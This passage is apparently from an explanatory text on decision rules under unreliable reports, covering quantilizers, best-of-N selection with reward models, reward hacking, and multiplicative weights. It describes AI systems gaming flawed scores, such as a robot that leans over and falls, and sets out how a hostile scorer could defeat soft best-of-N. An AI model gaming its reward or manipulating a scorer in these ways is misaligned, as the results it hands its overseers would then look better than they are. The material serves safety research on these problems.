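The guarantee also fails if an option's true value can depend on an earlier report. Suppose option 1 is worth 0.5, and its source reports 0 or 1 with equal probability. The supplier of option 2 hears that report before setting its product's quality, and makes option 2 worth 0.75 after a report of 1 and 0.25 after a report of 0. Option 2's source then reports 1 with probability equal to option 2's value, and 0 otherwise. A uniform pick earns 0.5 on average, while the coin-tossing rule earns 0.47 because it is more likely to pick the worse option. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that every other rule does worse than a uniform pick in some case like this.

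### The case for greedy choice with honest ratings

Atanasov, Mallmann-Trenn and Seven (2025), in *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty*, reach a conclusion much friendlier to argmax. They consider someone choosing among $n$ products, each with $m$ independent ratings on a scale from 1 to $r$. The regret in this single choice is the true value of the best product minus the expected true value of the one chosen. Whatever the true distribution of ratings, picking the highest average has a regret of at most

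$$(r-1)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{m}},$$

and no rule can make its worst-case regret shrink faster than this as $m$ grows.

For ten restaurants with 100 ratings each on a five-star scale, the formula gives a limit of 0.86 stars. A rule with the best possible rate may still not be the best possible rule, because the proof that no rule can do much better guarantees only that every rule has a worst case of at least about 0.016 stars here, far below the 0.86 limit.

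Atanasov and colleagues give an exact answer for the smallest case, with two products, one rating each, and only two possible ratings. If the true values differ by $\Delta$, argmax with a coin toss for ties has a regret of $\Delta(1-\Delta)/2$. This regret is largest at $\Delta = 1/2$, where it equals 1/8, and no rule has a lower worst-case regret.

This fits with the failure of argmax in the 0.6 and 0.55 example. When every report is either 0 or 1, the coin-tossing rule picks at random among the options with a report of 1, or among all of them if there are none. Argmax with random tie-breaking does the same, so the two rules differ only when reports can take values in between. With two options, the coin-tossing rule's regret still never exceeds 1/8, but argmax can do worse. If one option is worth 0.5 and its source reports 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the other is worth 0.99 and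 its source always reports 0.99, argmax has a regret of 0.245.

Unequal numbers of ratings are a bigger problem for argmax. Suppose product A has one rating and gets the top rating half the time, while product B has 100 ratings and gets the top rating 95% of the time. B will almost certainly have some low ratings, so A's average beats B's whenever A's one rating is the top one. Argmax therefore picks the worse product about half the time. Atanasov and colleagues prove that adding ratings for only one of two products can raise argmax's worst-case regret from 1/8 towards 1/4.

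Some bandit algorithms give a bonus to options with few ratings. Doing so makes this worse, because the chooser has no later choice in which to use what it learns. Thompson sampling has a similar drawback. When Atanasov and colleagues drew equal numbers of ratings per restaurant from 1.5 million Google reviews, argmax had lower average regret than both Thompson sampling and a uniform random pick in every setting they tried.

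### One liar among ten sources

All these guarantees assume that reports are right on average, or that ratings come honestly from each product's own record, so they may not hold when a source lies.

Suppose ten sources each back a different option. Nine are honest and report their option's true value. The tenth is hostile and reports 1 for an option worth 0. The table gives the expected payoff of four rules, first when the nine honest options are all worth 0.6, and then when one is worth 0.9 and eight are worth 0.1. In the last column, the tenth source is also honest and reports 0.

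| Rule | Nine worth 0.6, one liar | One worth 0.9, eight worth 0.1, one liar | One worth 0.9, eight worth 0.1, no liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Random pick from top three reports | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin-tossing rule | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Uniform pick | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With one liar, argmax gets a value of zero. In the first column, the chooser does best by ignoring the reports, because the only report that stands out is the lie. The coin-tossing rule does worse than a uniform pick there, so one lie breaks its guarantee. In the second column, the reports are useful despite the lie, because the chooser can use them to find which of the other options is worth 0.9.

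The last column shows how much reward protection gives up when every source is honest. Picking at random from the top three earns 0.37, while argmax earns 0.90. In the 0.9 example, if the chooser assigns probability $\pi$ to the tenth source lying, argmax earns $0.9(1-\pi)$ on average and the top-three rule earns about $0.37 - 0.03\pi$, so the top-three rule does better only when $\pi$ is above about 61%.

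A chooser might instead reject implausibly high reports. If it rejects everything above 0.95, it excludes the liar's report of 1, and argmax earns 0.6 in the first column and 0.9 in the second. But a liar who knows the cutoff can report 0.94, and argmax earns 0 again. Lowering the cutoff to 0.85 doesn't help, because the liar can then report 0.84, and the chooser also rejects the honest report of 0.9.

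The top-three rule doesn't have this weakness. Once the liar is in the top three, its chance of selection stays at one third no matter how much higher it raises its report.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* generalizes this cap. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market. The system might cause a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes. Its estimate of the plan's value would then be too high, like the liar's report, even though nobody lied.

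A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a set of probabilities over the options that the chooser already trusts, such as how often experienced staff would choose each one. It ranks the options by estimated value and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches $q$. It then picks one of these at random, keeping their relative probabilities the same as in the base. Picking at random from the top three of ten options is a quantilizer with a uniform base and $q = 0.3$. At $q = 1$ it copies the base, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches argmax over the options that have nonzero probability under the base.

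Let $D(a)$ be the chance that the base picks option $a$, and $Q(a)$ the chance that the quantilizer does. Let $c(a)$ be the option's hidden cost, which is how far its estimate exceeds its true value, and assume for now that $c(a)$ is never negative. Taylor's bound takes three steps to prove.

1. For an option that it keeps, the quantilizer divides the base probability by $q$. For an option it drops, the probability becomes 0. An option at the boundary may get something in between. So $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every option.
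2. Multiplying by the hidden cost gives $Q(a)\,c(a) \le D(a)\,c(a)/q$, since the cost isn't negative.
3. Adding up over all the options gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times the base's. In the ten-source example, the liar's option has a hidden cost of 1 and the others have none, so a uniform pick has an expected hidden cost of 0.1. The bound for the top-three rule is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, which equals the rule's actual expected hidden cost. When the honest options are worth 0.6, the top three reports average 0.73, and subtracting 0.33 gives the 0.40 in the table.

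If the chooser knows only that the base's expected hidden cost is at most $k$, the quantilizer has the highest average estimate of any rule with the same worst-case limit on that cost. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's argument for this. For any rule $S$, an adversary can put all the hidden cost on the option $a$ with the largest ratio $S(a)/D(a)$, which is the option's probability under the rule divided by its probability under the base. If that option's hidden cost is $k/D(a)$, the base has an expected cost of exactly $k$, but the rule has an expected cost of $k$ times the ratio. To limit its expected cost to $k/q$, a rule must therefore keep every ratio at or below $1/q$. The quantilizer has the highest average estimate among such rules because it gives the top-ranked options as much probability as this limit allows.

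If a rule might pick an option that the base never picks, the rule's possible loss has no limit, because however bad that option is, it adds nothing to the base's expected loss. Rules that add a bonus for resembling the base to each option's estimate and pick the highest total have a similar problem, because when the base spreads its probability over very many options, the chosen one may have almost no probability under the base.

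The best value of $q$ depends on the reports. With $k = 0.1$, the guaranteed payoff is the average estimate of the options kept minus $0.1/q$. If the nine honest options are each worth 0.6, the best choice is $q = 1$, which guarantees 0.54. If one honest option is worth 0.9 and the other eight are worth 0.1 each, the best choice is $q = 0.2$. The chooser then picks the liar's option or the one worth 0.9 with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 0.45.

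The bound is useful only if harm is rare enough under the base distribution. If experienced staff cause a disaster once in 1,000 choices, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could cause one in up to 10% of its choices. A uniform pick over sources may be a poor base, because a hostile party can add sources. Suppose the liar registers ten more sources under false names, and each reports a value of 1 for a different worthless option. Eleven of the twenty options are now worthless, and the top three reports are all lies. The top-three rule then earns nothing. The bound still holds, but it is useless because it allows a hidden cost of more than 1.

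Carey shows that the guarantee also fails if there is no limit on how far an option's true value can exceed its estimate. Suppose the base picks equally between option X, with an estimate of 1 and a hidden cost of 10, and option Y, with an estimate of 0 and a hidden benefit of 10. The base looks safe because the hidden cost and benefit cancel on average, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ always picks X. If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden costs do, the best guarantee comes from either argmax or copying the base. If neither has a limit, only copying the base has any guarantee.

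The experimental evidence is mixed. Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games in which the score given to the AI differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. Systems trained to maximize the score made the robot lean over and fall. The quantilizers imitated the higher-scoring human demonstrations and did better than the maximizers in all three games.

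Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those two was a pinball game, the only one of the three games where Taylor's guarantee applied in theory. The experiments were small, with five training runs per method, and the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem. A related method, soft best-of-N, replaces the sharp cutoff with selection probabilities that rise smoothly with the score.

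### Choosing when some candidates are impostors

A quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution. *Byzantine Game Theory* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) instead assumes that the chooser knows how many reports may be false, but not which ones. In its example, four boxes are labelled 8, 7, 5 and 4. Three contain the amounts on their labels and one is empty. A player may open one box, and an adversary who knows the player's rule decides which box is empty.

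Any fixed choice earns 0 in the worst case, since the adversary can empty that box. Tossing a fair coin between the boxes labelled 8 and 7 guarantees an average of at least 3.5. Picking the 7 slightly more often than the 8, so that the average loss is the same whichever of the two is emptied, raises the guarantee to 3.73. The best rule picks among the top three boxes, with probabilities of 27%, 31% and 43% for the 8, 7 and 5, and guarantees 4.27. The same method on all four boxes guarantees 4.18.

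In general, if $t$ of the reports may be false, the best rule for a single pick chooses among the top $i$ reports with probabilities proportional to 1/report. Its guaranteed payoff is

$$\frac{i - t}{\sum_{j=1}^{i} 1/v_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the $j$-th highest report, and the chooser tries each $i$ above $t$ to find the one that makes this largest. Higher reports get smaller probabilities because they would do more damage if they turned out to be false.

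In the ten-source example, this rule earns 0.56 when the honest options are worth 0.6, and 0.47 when one is worth 0.9 and eight are worth 0.1. In both cases it earns more than every rule in the table. But with no liar, it earns only 0.11, less than a uniform pick would. Because the report of 0.9 could be the false one, the rule picks that option less than 2% of the time.

The guarantee also assumes that the reports are fixed, but a liar can choose what to report. In the 0.9 example, the liar does more damage by reporting 0.2 than by reporting 1. The rule still chooses between the top two reports, but now it picks the lower one, the liar's, 82% of the time. The expected payoff falls from 0.47 to 0.16, which is below the 0.17 from a uniform pick. Announcing this rule therefore gives a hostile source a reason to understate its claim.

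Constantinescu and Wattenhofer also extend the method to picking a team. Suppose seven people apply for five places on a chess team and claim skill levels of 12, 8, 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2. At most one is an impostor, who would contribute nothing. The five highest claims add up to 38, so choosing those candidates guarantees a total of at least 26, which is what remains if the top candidate is the impostor. The best randomized rule guarantees an average of 27. It always takes the candidates who claim 8, 8, 6 and 4, and gives the last place to the candidate claiming 12 with probability 2/3 and to the one claiming 3 with probability 1/3.

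Randomizing adds little here because one impostor can ruin only one of the five places. Randomizing matters most when there may be at least as many impostors as places, since any fixed team could then consist entirely of impostors. An organizer who doesn't know how many impostors to expect can assume that all but one of the candidates are impostors, but Constantinescu and Wattenhofer note that this may be far too cautious.

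These guarantees are averages over the random draw, but the hospital would draw only once. Even the best rule for the ten sources has a 47% chance of picking the liar's option when the liar reports 1 and the best honest option is worth 0.9.

### Taking the median of several scores

Randomizing is less necessary when several sources score each plan. The hospital can then find each plan's median score, the middle one when its scores are put in order, and pick the plan with the highest median.

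Suppose an option has $2k+1$ scores, and at most $k$ of them are dishonest. The median can't be higher than every honest score, because then it and the $k$ scores above it would all be dishonest, which is more than $k$. For the same reason, it can't be lower than every honest score. So the median lies between the lowest and highest honest scores, whatever the dishonest sources report.

Plan C had the highest average score, but the median scores for plans A, B and C are 5, 7 and 5, so the hospital picks plan B, the best of the three. The consultant can't prevent this by changing his scores, even if he knows the rule in advance. The two AI models gave plan B a 7 and an 8, so its median can't fall below 7, while plan A's can't rise above 6 and plan C's can't rise above 5.

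The consultant would have more influence if the honest scorers disagreed. Suppose they gave plan B a 4 and an 8, and plan C a 3 and a 7. He could then lower plan B's median to 4 and raise plan C's to 7, and the hospital would pick plan C. He can't move the median outside the range of the honest scores, but he can move it within that range, so the protection is strongest when the honest scorers mostly agree.

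When everyone is honest, the median is less accurate than the average because it makes less use of the scores. With three honest scorers whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of 0.58 and the median 0.67. This loss is small compared with that of the top-three rule, which earned 0.37 instead of 0.90 when there was no liar.

But the median requires several scores for each option. In the ten-source example each option has only one, so its median is the source's own report, and the liar's option still ranks first. The median also requires an honest majority. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer point out that in the similar problem of reaching agreement among computers, no method works once half of them may be corrupt, because the corrupt ones can outvote the rest.

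Honest scorers can also lead the hospital to the wrong plan if they share a mistake. Suppose plan C is really worth 9 and the consultant honestly scores it 9, but both AI models underrate it in the same way. Taking the median then discards the consultant's score, and the hospital still picks plan B.

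## Experiments on picking the best of many AI outputs with an unreliable scorer

In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N answers to the same question, another AI model scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. This is the greedy rule with one source scoring every option, so there are no other scores to take a median of. The scorer is usually a *reward model*, which developers train on thousands of comparisons showing which of two answers a person preferred.

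Because of the optimizer's curse, the winning score will tend to be too high. *Reward hacking* is a worse problem, in which the winning score keeps rising as the number of outputs, N, grows, while the true quality of the winning answer falls.

### Why a wider search can make answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave an early demonstration. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large reward model define true quality and trained smaller scorers to imitate it. They then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 candidates. True quality rose at first and later fell, and the gain over a single answer closely followed

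$$\alpha d - \beta d^2, \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection pulls the output away from what the model usually writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, true quality would peak at about 150 candidates and return to its starting level at about 24 million.

Random error alone can't explain the fall in quality. If true quality and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, Smith and Winkler's correction applies, and a higher score always means higher expected quality. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer that has learned to reward length because longer answers were better in its training data. A wide search will find answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

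Training the scorer on more data improves the best achievable output quality, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true quality each reached at any N up to 8,192. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under the theory behind this curve, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4. A plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well, so the exact curve is unsettled, but a straight line fitted far worse.

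### Soft best-of-N

*Soft best-of-N* replaces the final argmax with a softmax draw among the N candidates. A candidate with score $s_i$ is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{\eta s_i}$. At $\eta = 0$ the user gets an ordinary answer from the model, and as $\eta$ grows the rule approaches best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the rule and proved that, as N grows, it approaches an ideal version that multiplies the model's probability of each answer by $e^{\eta \times \text{score}}$ and rescales. Aouad and colleagues found that their curve fitted this ideal version about as well as it fitted best-of-N, so sampling this way doesn't remove the need for training data.

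Softening does limit the damage that one mistaken score can do. Suppose the model writes a particular answer with probability $p$.

1. Under best-of-N, the answer can win only if it is among the N candidates, so its chance of winning is at most $Np$.
2. Under soft best-of-N with scores between 0 and 1, the answer's weight in the draw is at most $e^\eta$, and every other candidate's weight is at least 1. So if it is a candidate, it wins with probability at most $e^\eta/(e^\eta + N - 1)$.
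3. It could appear in any of N places, so its overall chance of winning is at most $Np$ times that fraction, which is never more than $e^\eta p$.

The limit is like a quantilizer's, with $e^\eta$ in place of $1/q$, and holds for any N. Suppose the model writes a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the scorer mistakenly gives it the top score. Best-of-N with 1,000 candidates returns that answer about 9.5% of the time, compared with at most 0.2% for soft best-of-N with $\eta = 3$. Soft best-of-N would also return an equally rare excellent answer at most 0.2% of the time.

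Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how to choose the settings. They state a theorem that, as the number of candidates N grows under best-of-N, true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem is too general because it allows any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose an answer is good if its score lies between the 80th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and is worthless otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 19% of the time with one candidate, 80% with ten, 10% with a thousand and almost always with 100,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which includes the case of a scorer that is reliable except near the top.

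The theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-N, but Khalaf and colleagues have a method for setting $\eta$, which they call HedgeTune. It needs a sample of answers with both a score and a rating of true quality, perhaps from a more expensive judge. It converts the scores to percentiles and looks for the $\eta$ at which

$$E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\text{true quality},\ \text{score percentile})\big] = 0.$$

The covariance weights each of the N candidates in a batch by its probability of being drawn, and the expectation averages over batches. If this average is positive, higher-scoring answers among the likely winners still tend to be better, so raising $\eta$ improves the result; if it is negative, raising $\eta$ makes the result worse.

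In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the scores of the best ones, so that among these, better summaries scored lower. They measured success by how often the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true quality. With only the top 5% reversed, soft selection at the best $\eta$ did about 10% better than best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates.

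They also trained small scorers on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where reward hacking appeared, soft selection with a well-chosen $\eta$ reached about the same peak as best-of-N with the best N, and stayed nearly level as N grew. Soft selection therefore mostly protected against choosing N badly. A developer with true ratings for tuning $\eta$ could use them to tune N instead. With some scorers, true quality fell from the start, and the best setting was $\eta = 0$.

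### A test on simulated robots

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues compared hard and soft selection on a simulated robot arm. An AI model proposed N short sequences of movements, and a scorer predicted the result of each one in a physics simulator. The robot carried out the chosen sequence, and then the model proposed N more. The score gave equal weight to progress on the task and to safety, which included avoiding simulated human hands. The robot attempted each of 60 tasks ten times at every setting, with N ranging from 1 to 75.

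The researchers introduced three errors into the scorer's simulator, one at a time, without changing the world in which the robot acted. The first was random noise in the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The second made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third made it respond too strongly. For comparison, they ran a "perfect" scorer with none of these errors.

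Overall, more candidates helped a little even when the scorer was flawed. The main measure was *safe completion*, finishing the task without breaking a safety rule. Averaged over the three errors, it rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. With the perfect scorer, it rose to 49.8%.

In some groups of tasks, though, the wider search gave worse results. On the hardest tasks involving simulated people, where the scorer's simulator made the arm respond too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. The share of attempts that broke a safety rule rose from 10% to 18%. The fall in safe completion was 6 attempts out of 50, and the researchers picked this group after seeing the results. With 18 attempts per task instead of ten, they found a similar fall, from 77% to 64%. But the average winning score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so this is not a clear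 case of reward hacking.

The easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks are a better example. With errors in object positions, the average winning score rose from 0.182 at N = 30 to 0.202 at N = 75. The accurate score for the same choices fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217, and the number of safe completions out of 50 fell from 16 to 10.

Individual decisions give stronger evidence of what goes wrong. Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule to saved decisions with errors in object positions. The rule first discarded every candidate with a predicted safety violation. The number of chosen actions that still broke a safety rule rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The scorer had predicted no violation for any of these actions, so no filter based on its predictions could have removed them.

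The table compares hard and soft selection at N = 75 over all 60 tasks. Each figure comes from 600 attempts and has a 90% interval in brackets. The researchers tried four values of $\eta$, scaled to the typical spread of the scores, and the table gives the best result for each error.

| Scorer's error | Hard selection | Soft selection | Best $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% (45.3–52.0) | 53.0% (49.6–56.3) | 16 |
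| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% (44.5–51.2) | 52.2% (48.8–55.5) | 8 |
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% (41.2–47.9) | 45.8% (42.5–49.2) | 2 |
| None | 49.8% (46.5–53.2) | not reported | |

Soft selection did better with every error, but neither of the two 4.3-point gains is conclusive. Assuming the attempts are independent, the 90% interval for each gain runs from about −0.4 to 9.1 points. Averaging the two gains narrows the interval to between 1.0 and 7.7. But picking the best of four settings on the same data is itself a case of the optimizer's curse, and could have inflated each gain by up to about 2 points. With very soft selection ($\eta = 0.5$), most of the improvement over a single candidate disappeared. No single setting was best for every error and both measures, and Khattar and colleagues call soft selection "a modest mitigation".

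Surprisingly, soft selection with a flawed scorer matched or beat hard selection with a perfect one. Chance could explain this, since 53.0% is only 3.2 points above 49.8%, with a 90% interval from about −1.6 to 7.9. The perfect scorer also modeled only the physics perfectly. It looked five steps ahead in attempts that could last 200 steps, and it used a rough formula for progress. Always taking the highest short-term score may not be the best way to finish a task, and a random draw could partly make up for that. Running soft selection with the perfect scorer would test this explanation, but Khattar and colleagues report no such run. The perfect scorer still had the fewest safety violations, in 4.5% of attempts, compared with 5.2%, 7.2% and 8.2% for soft selection at the settings in the table.

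Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights on safety and progress. This reversed the decline on the hardest tasks involving people, where safe completion now rose from 80% to 86% between N = 30 and N = 75. But the new weights didn't work in general. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, they lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% across 57 tasks that the researchers had not used to fit the weights.

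### Marking down uncertain scores

A chooser can also keep the greedy rule and lower the scores that are most likely to be wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalized unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to predict the scorer's internal response to ordinary answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it trained on, so the method subtracts a penalty from that answer's score. It then picks the answer with the highest remaining score.

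The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a small Llama model with 512 candidates per question. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard is a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. Yu and colleagues trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems.

| Test | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
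| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, but on the two harder ones, picking the most familiar answer without using the scorer worked better still. The gain on GSM8K is also smaller when the number of candidates is well chosen. The scorer alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates, while the combined method peaked at 82.6%.

This approach assumes that the scorer is reliable on familiar answers and that good answers look familiar. In one example, a long, wrong answer that the scorer had ranked first out of 1,000 fell to 996th after the penalty. That answer also ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from removing badly formatted answers.

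Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, also call their method pessimism, but it is a randomized rule. They first show why best-of-N can go wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers, with scores between 0 and 1. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as it was under the model, so it multiplies the average squared error by at most N, and the average error on the chosen answer is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for 100 candidates and 1 for 10,000, which is the whole range of the scores. They also prove that in some cases the loss does grow at about this rate.

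The rule sets a cutoff and picks each candidate with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, a candidate scoring 0.9 is twice as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.7, and one scoring 0.4 can't be picked. An extreme score therefore raises a candidate's chances less than it would under the exponential formula.

If the model writes the ideal answer with probability $p$, the rule's expected shortfall is at most a constant times $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$, however large N is. For example, when $p$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, the limit is 0.1 times the constant. No rule can guarantee a better rate in general. To get this guarantee, the chooser must set the rule using both $\varepsilon$ and $p$, which it may not know.

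Huang and colleagues tested the rule with 8,192 candidates per question and its main setting tuned for each task. On GSM8K with the smallest of four scorers, best-of-N lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini model by 5.6%, while their rule raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest scorer, their rule raised accuracy by 12.4% and best-of-N raised it by 13.1%, but these results are too close to show which method is better. Yu and colleagues consider the rule too conservative in practice because it is less likely to pick good answers that are only slightly unusual. The main experiments in these papers don't compare soft best-of-N with an unfamiliarity penalty on the same answers, so they don't show which of those two works better.

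### If the scorer were hostile

The scorers in these experiments make mistakes, but the mistakes aren't designed to get a particular answer chosen, so the results don't measure protection against a hostile scorer. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold if the model writing the answers learns to manipulate the scorer.

An adversary who controls the scorer and knows the selection rule can easily defeat soft best-of-N if the scores have no limit. Suppose there are 75 candidates, $\eta$ is 1, and the adversary gives all but one a score of 0. If the remaining candidate gets a score of 4.3, it wins half the time. With a score of 10, it wins 99.7% of the time.

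Restricting scores to the range from 0 to 1 restores the limit of $e^\eta p$, even against a hostile scorer, as long as the scorer can't influence what the model writes. With $\eta = 3$, the limit is about 20 times the model's own rate of harmful answers. That is useful if the model writes a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, but if it writes one in every ten, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless.

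A penalty for unfamiliar answers doesn't stop a hostile scorer from giving a high score to a harmful answer that looks ordinary. Yu and colleagues' method also calculates the penalty from the scorer's internal responses, which the builder of a hostile scorer could have designed to make the harmful answer look familiar.

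## Multiplicative weights and EXP3 when outcomes are observed truthfully

When the same choice comes up many times, the chooser can adjust based on past results. But even if nobody falsifies those results, an adversary may control what the options are worth, as the radio jammer does.

Suppose a transmitter has ten channels and sends one message in each of 10,000 time slots. In each slot the jammer decides which channels to block, knowing the transmitter's rule but not its random draws. The loss is 1 if the message is blocked and 0 if it gets through. With losses instead of payoffs, regret is the chooser's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option.

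### Why every deterministic rule fails

If the transmitter's rule uses no randomness, the jammer can work out the next channel, block it and leave the other nine open. The transmitter then loses all 10,000 messages. The jammer makes 10,000 blocks across ten channels, so it blocks at least one channel no more than 1,000 times. In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour use the same argument to show that, over $T$ rounds with $K$ options, an adversary can make any deterministic rule lose $T$ while the best option loses at most $T/K$.

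The simplest deterministic rule is to *follow the leader*, picking the option with the lowest total loss so far. This is the greedy rule applied to past results, and it can fail badly even on a simple repeating pattern. The table shows a two-option version of a test sequence from *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018).

| Round | Totals before the round (A, B) | Leader | Loss of A | Loss of B | Leader's loss |
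|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | tie | 0.5 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.5, 0 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5, 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5, 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the pattern continues for 100 rounds, a chooser who follows the leader loses at least 99, while A loses 49.5 and B loses 50. The follower does worse here than in the earlier example of two horses taking turns to win, because the half point in round 1 prevents the ties that occasionally let the follower win in that example.

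Following the leader is still about as good as a deterministic rule can be in the worst case. Blum and Mansour prove that when every loss is 0 or 1, following the leader loses at most $KL^* + K - 1$, where $K$ is the number of options and $L^*$ is the best option's total loss. Choosing at random among tied leaders reduces the multiplier on $L^*$ from $K$ to $1 + \ln K$, or from 10 to about 3.3 for ten channels. But that rule never chooses an option that is even one loss behind.

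### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights gives every option a chance that shrinks smoothly as its losses grow.

1. Give each option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick option $i$ with probability $p_i = w_i / W$, where $w_i$ is its weight and $W$ is the total weight.
3. After the round, multiply each option's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss in that round, between 0 and 1.

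$\eta$ is the *learning rate*. With $\eta = 0.043$, one blocked slot cuts a channel's weight by about 4%, and a channel with 100 more blocked slots than another has about 1.4% of the other's weight.

On the sequence in the table, the leader is always half a point ahead. With $\eta = 0.24$, a suitable rate for 100 rounds, the chooser picks the leader 53% of the time. Its expected loss is about 52.7, so its regret is about 3.

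To prove that this works for any sequence of losses, we track the total weight. Let $m_t = \sum_i p_i \ell_i$ be the chooser's expected loss in round $t$, and let $L$ be its expected total loss.

1. Round $t$ multiplies the total weight by $\sum_i p_i e^{-\eta \ell_i}$. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, this is at most $e^{-\eta m_t + \eta^2/8}$.
2. The total weight starts at $K$, so after $T$ rounds it is at most $K e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$.
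3. The best option's weight is then $e^{-\eta L^*}$, and the total can't be smaller than that.
4. Comparing the logarithms of these two quantities and rearranging gives

$$L - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The rule loses heavily only in rounds where the total weight also falls a lot, and the total can't fall below the best option's weight.

A low learning rate makes $\ln K/\eta$ large, because the chooser takes too long to abandon bad options. A high one makes $\eta T/8$ large, because the chooser overreacts to recent losses. The two terms are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$, which gives the lowest bound:

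$$L - L^* \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T \ln K}{2}}.$$

For ten channels and 10,000 slots, the best rate is about 0.043 and the bound on losses beyond the best channel's is about 107. If the jammer blocks one of the channels only 200 times, the transmitter loses at most 307 messages in expectation, however the jammer treats the other nine. If the jammer instead blocks one channel per slot and blocks all ten equally often, each channel loses 1,000 messages and the bound on the transmitter's expected loss is 1,107. A transmitter that ignored the results and picked channels uniformly at random would lose 1,000 in expectation, because learning helps only if some channel is better than the rest.

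The bound is an average over the transmitter's draws. With 95% probability, bad luck adds no more than about 122 lost messages.

A higher learning rate gives a better bound if the chooser knows that the best option's total loss, $L^*$, will be small. With a version of the rule that multiplies a weight by $1 - \eta$ after each loss of 1, Blum and Mansour obtain a regret of at most $2\sqrt{L^* \ln K}$. If the best channel is blocked 200 times, this bound is about 43 instead of 107. A chooser who doesn't know $L^*$ can start with a guess and double it when necessary, though this adds some regret.

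No rule guarantees doing nearly as well as someone who always switches to the right option. In each slot, the jammer could block every channel except the one the transmitter is least likely to use. The transmitter picks the open channel at most 10% of the time, so it loses at least 9,000 messages in expectation, while someone who knew the open channel would lose none. This is why regret compares the chooser with the best *single* option.

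### Weighted majority

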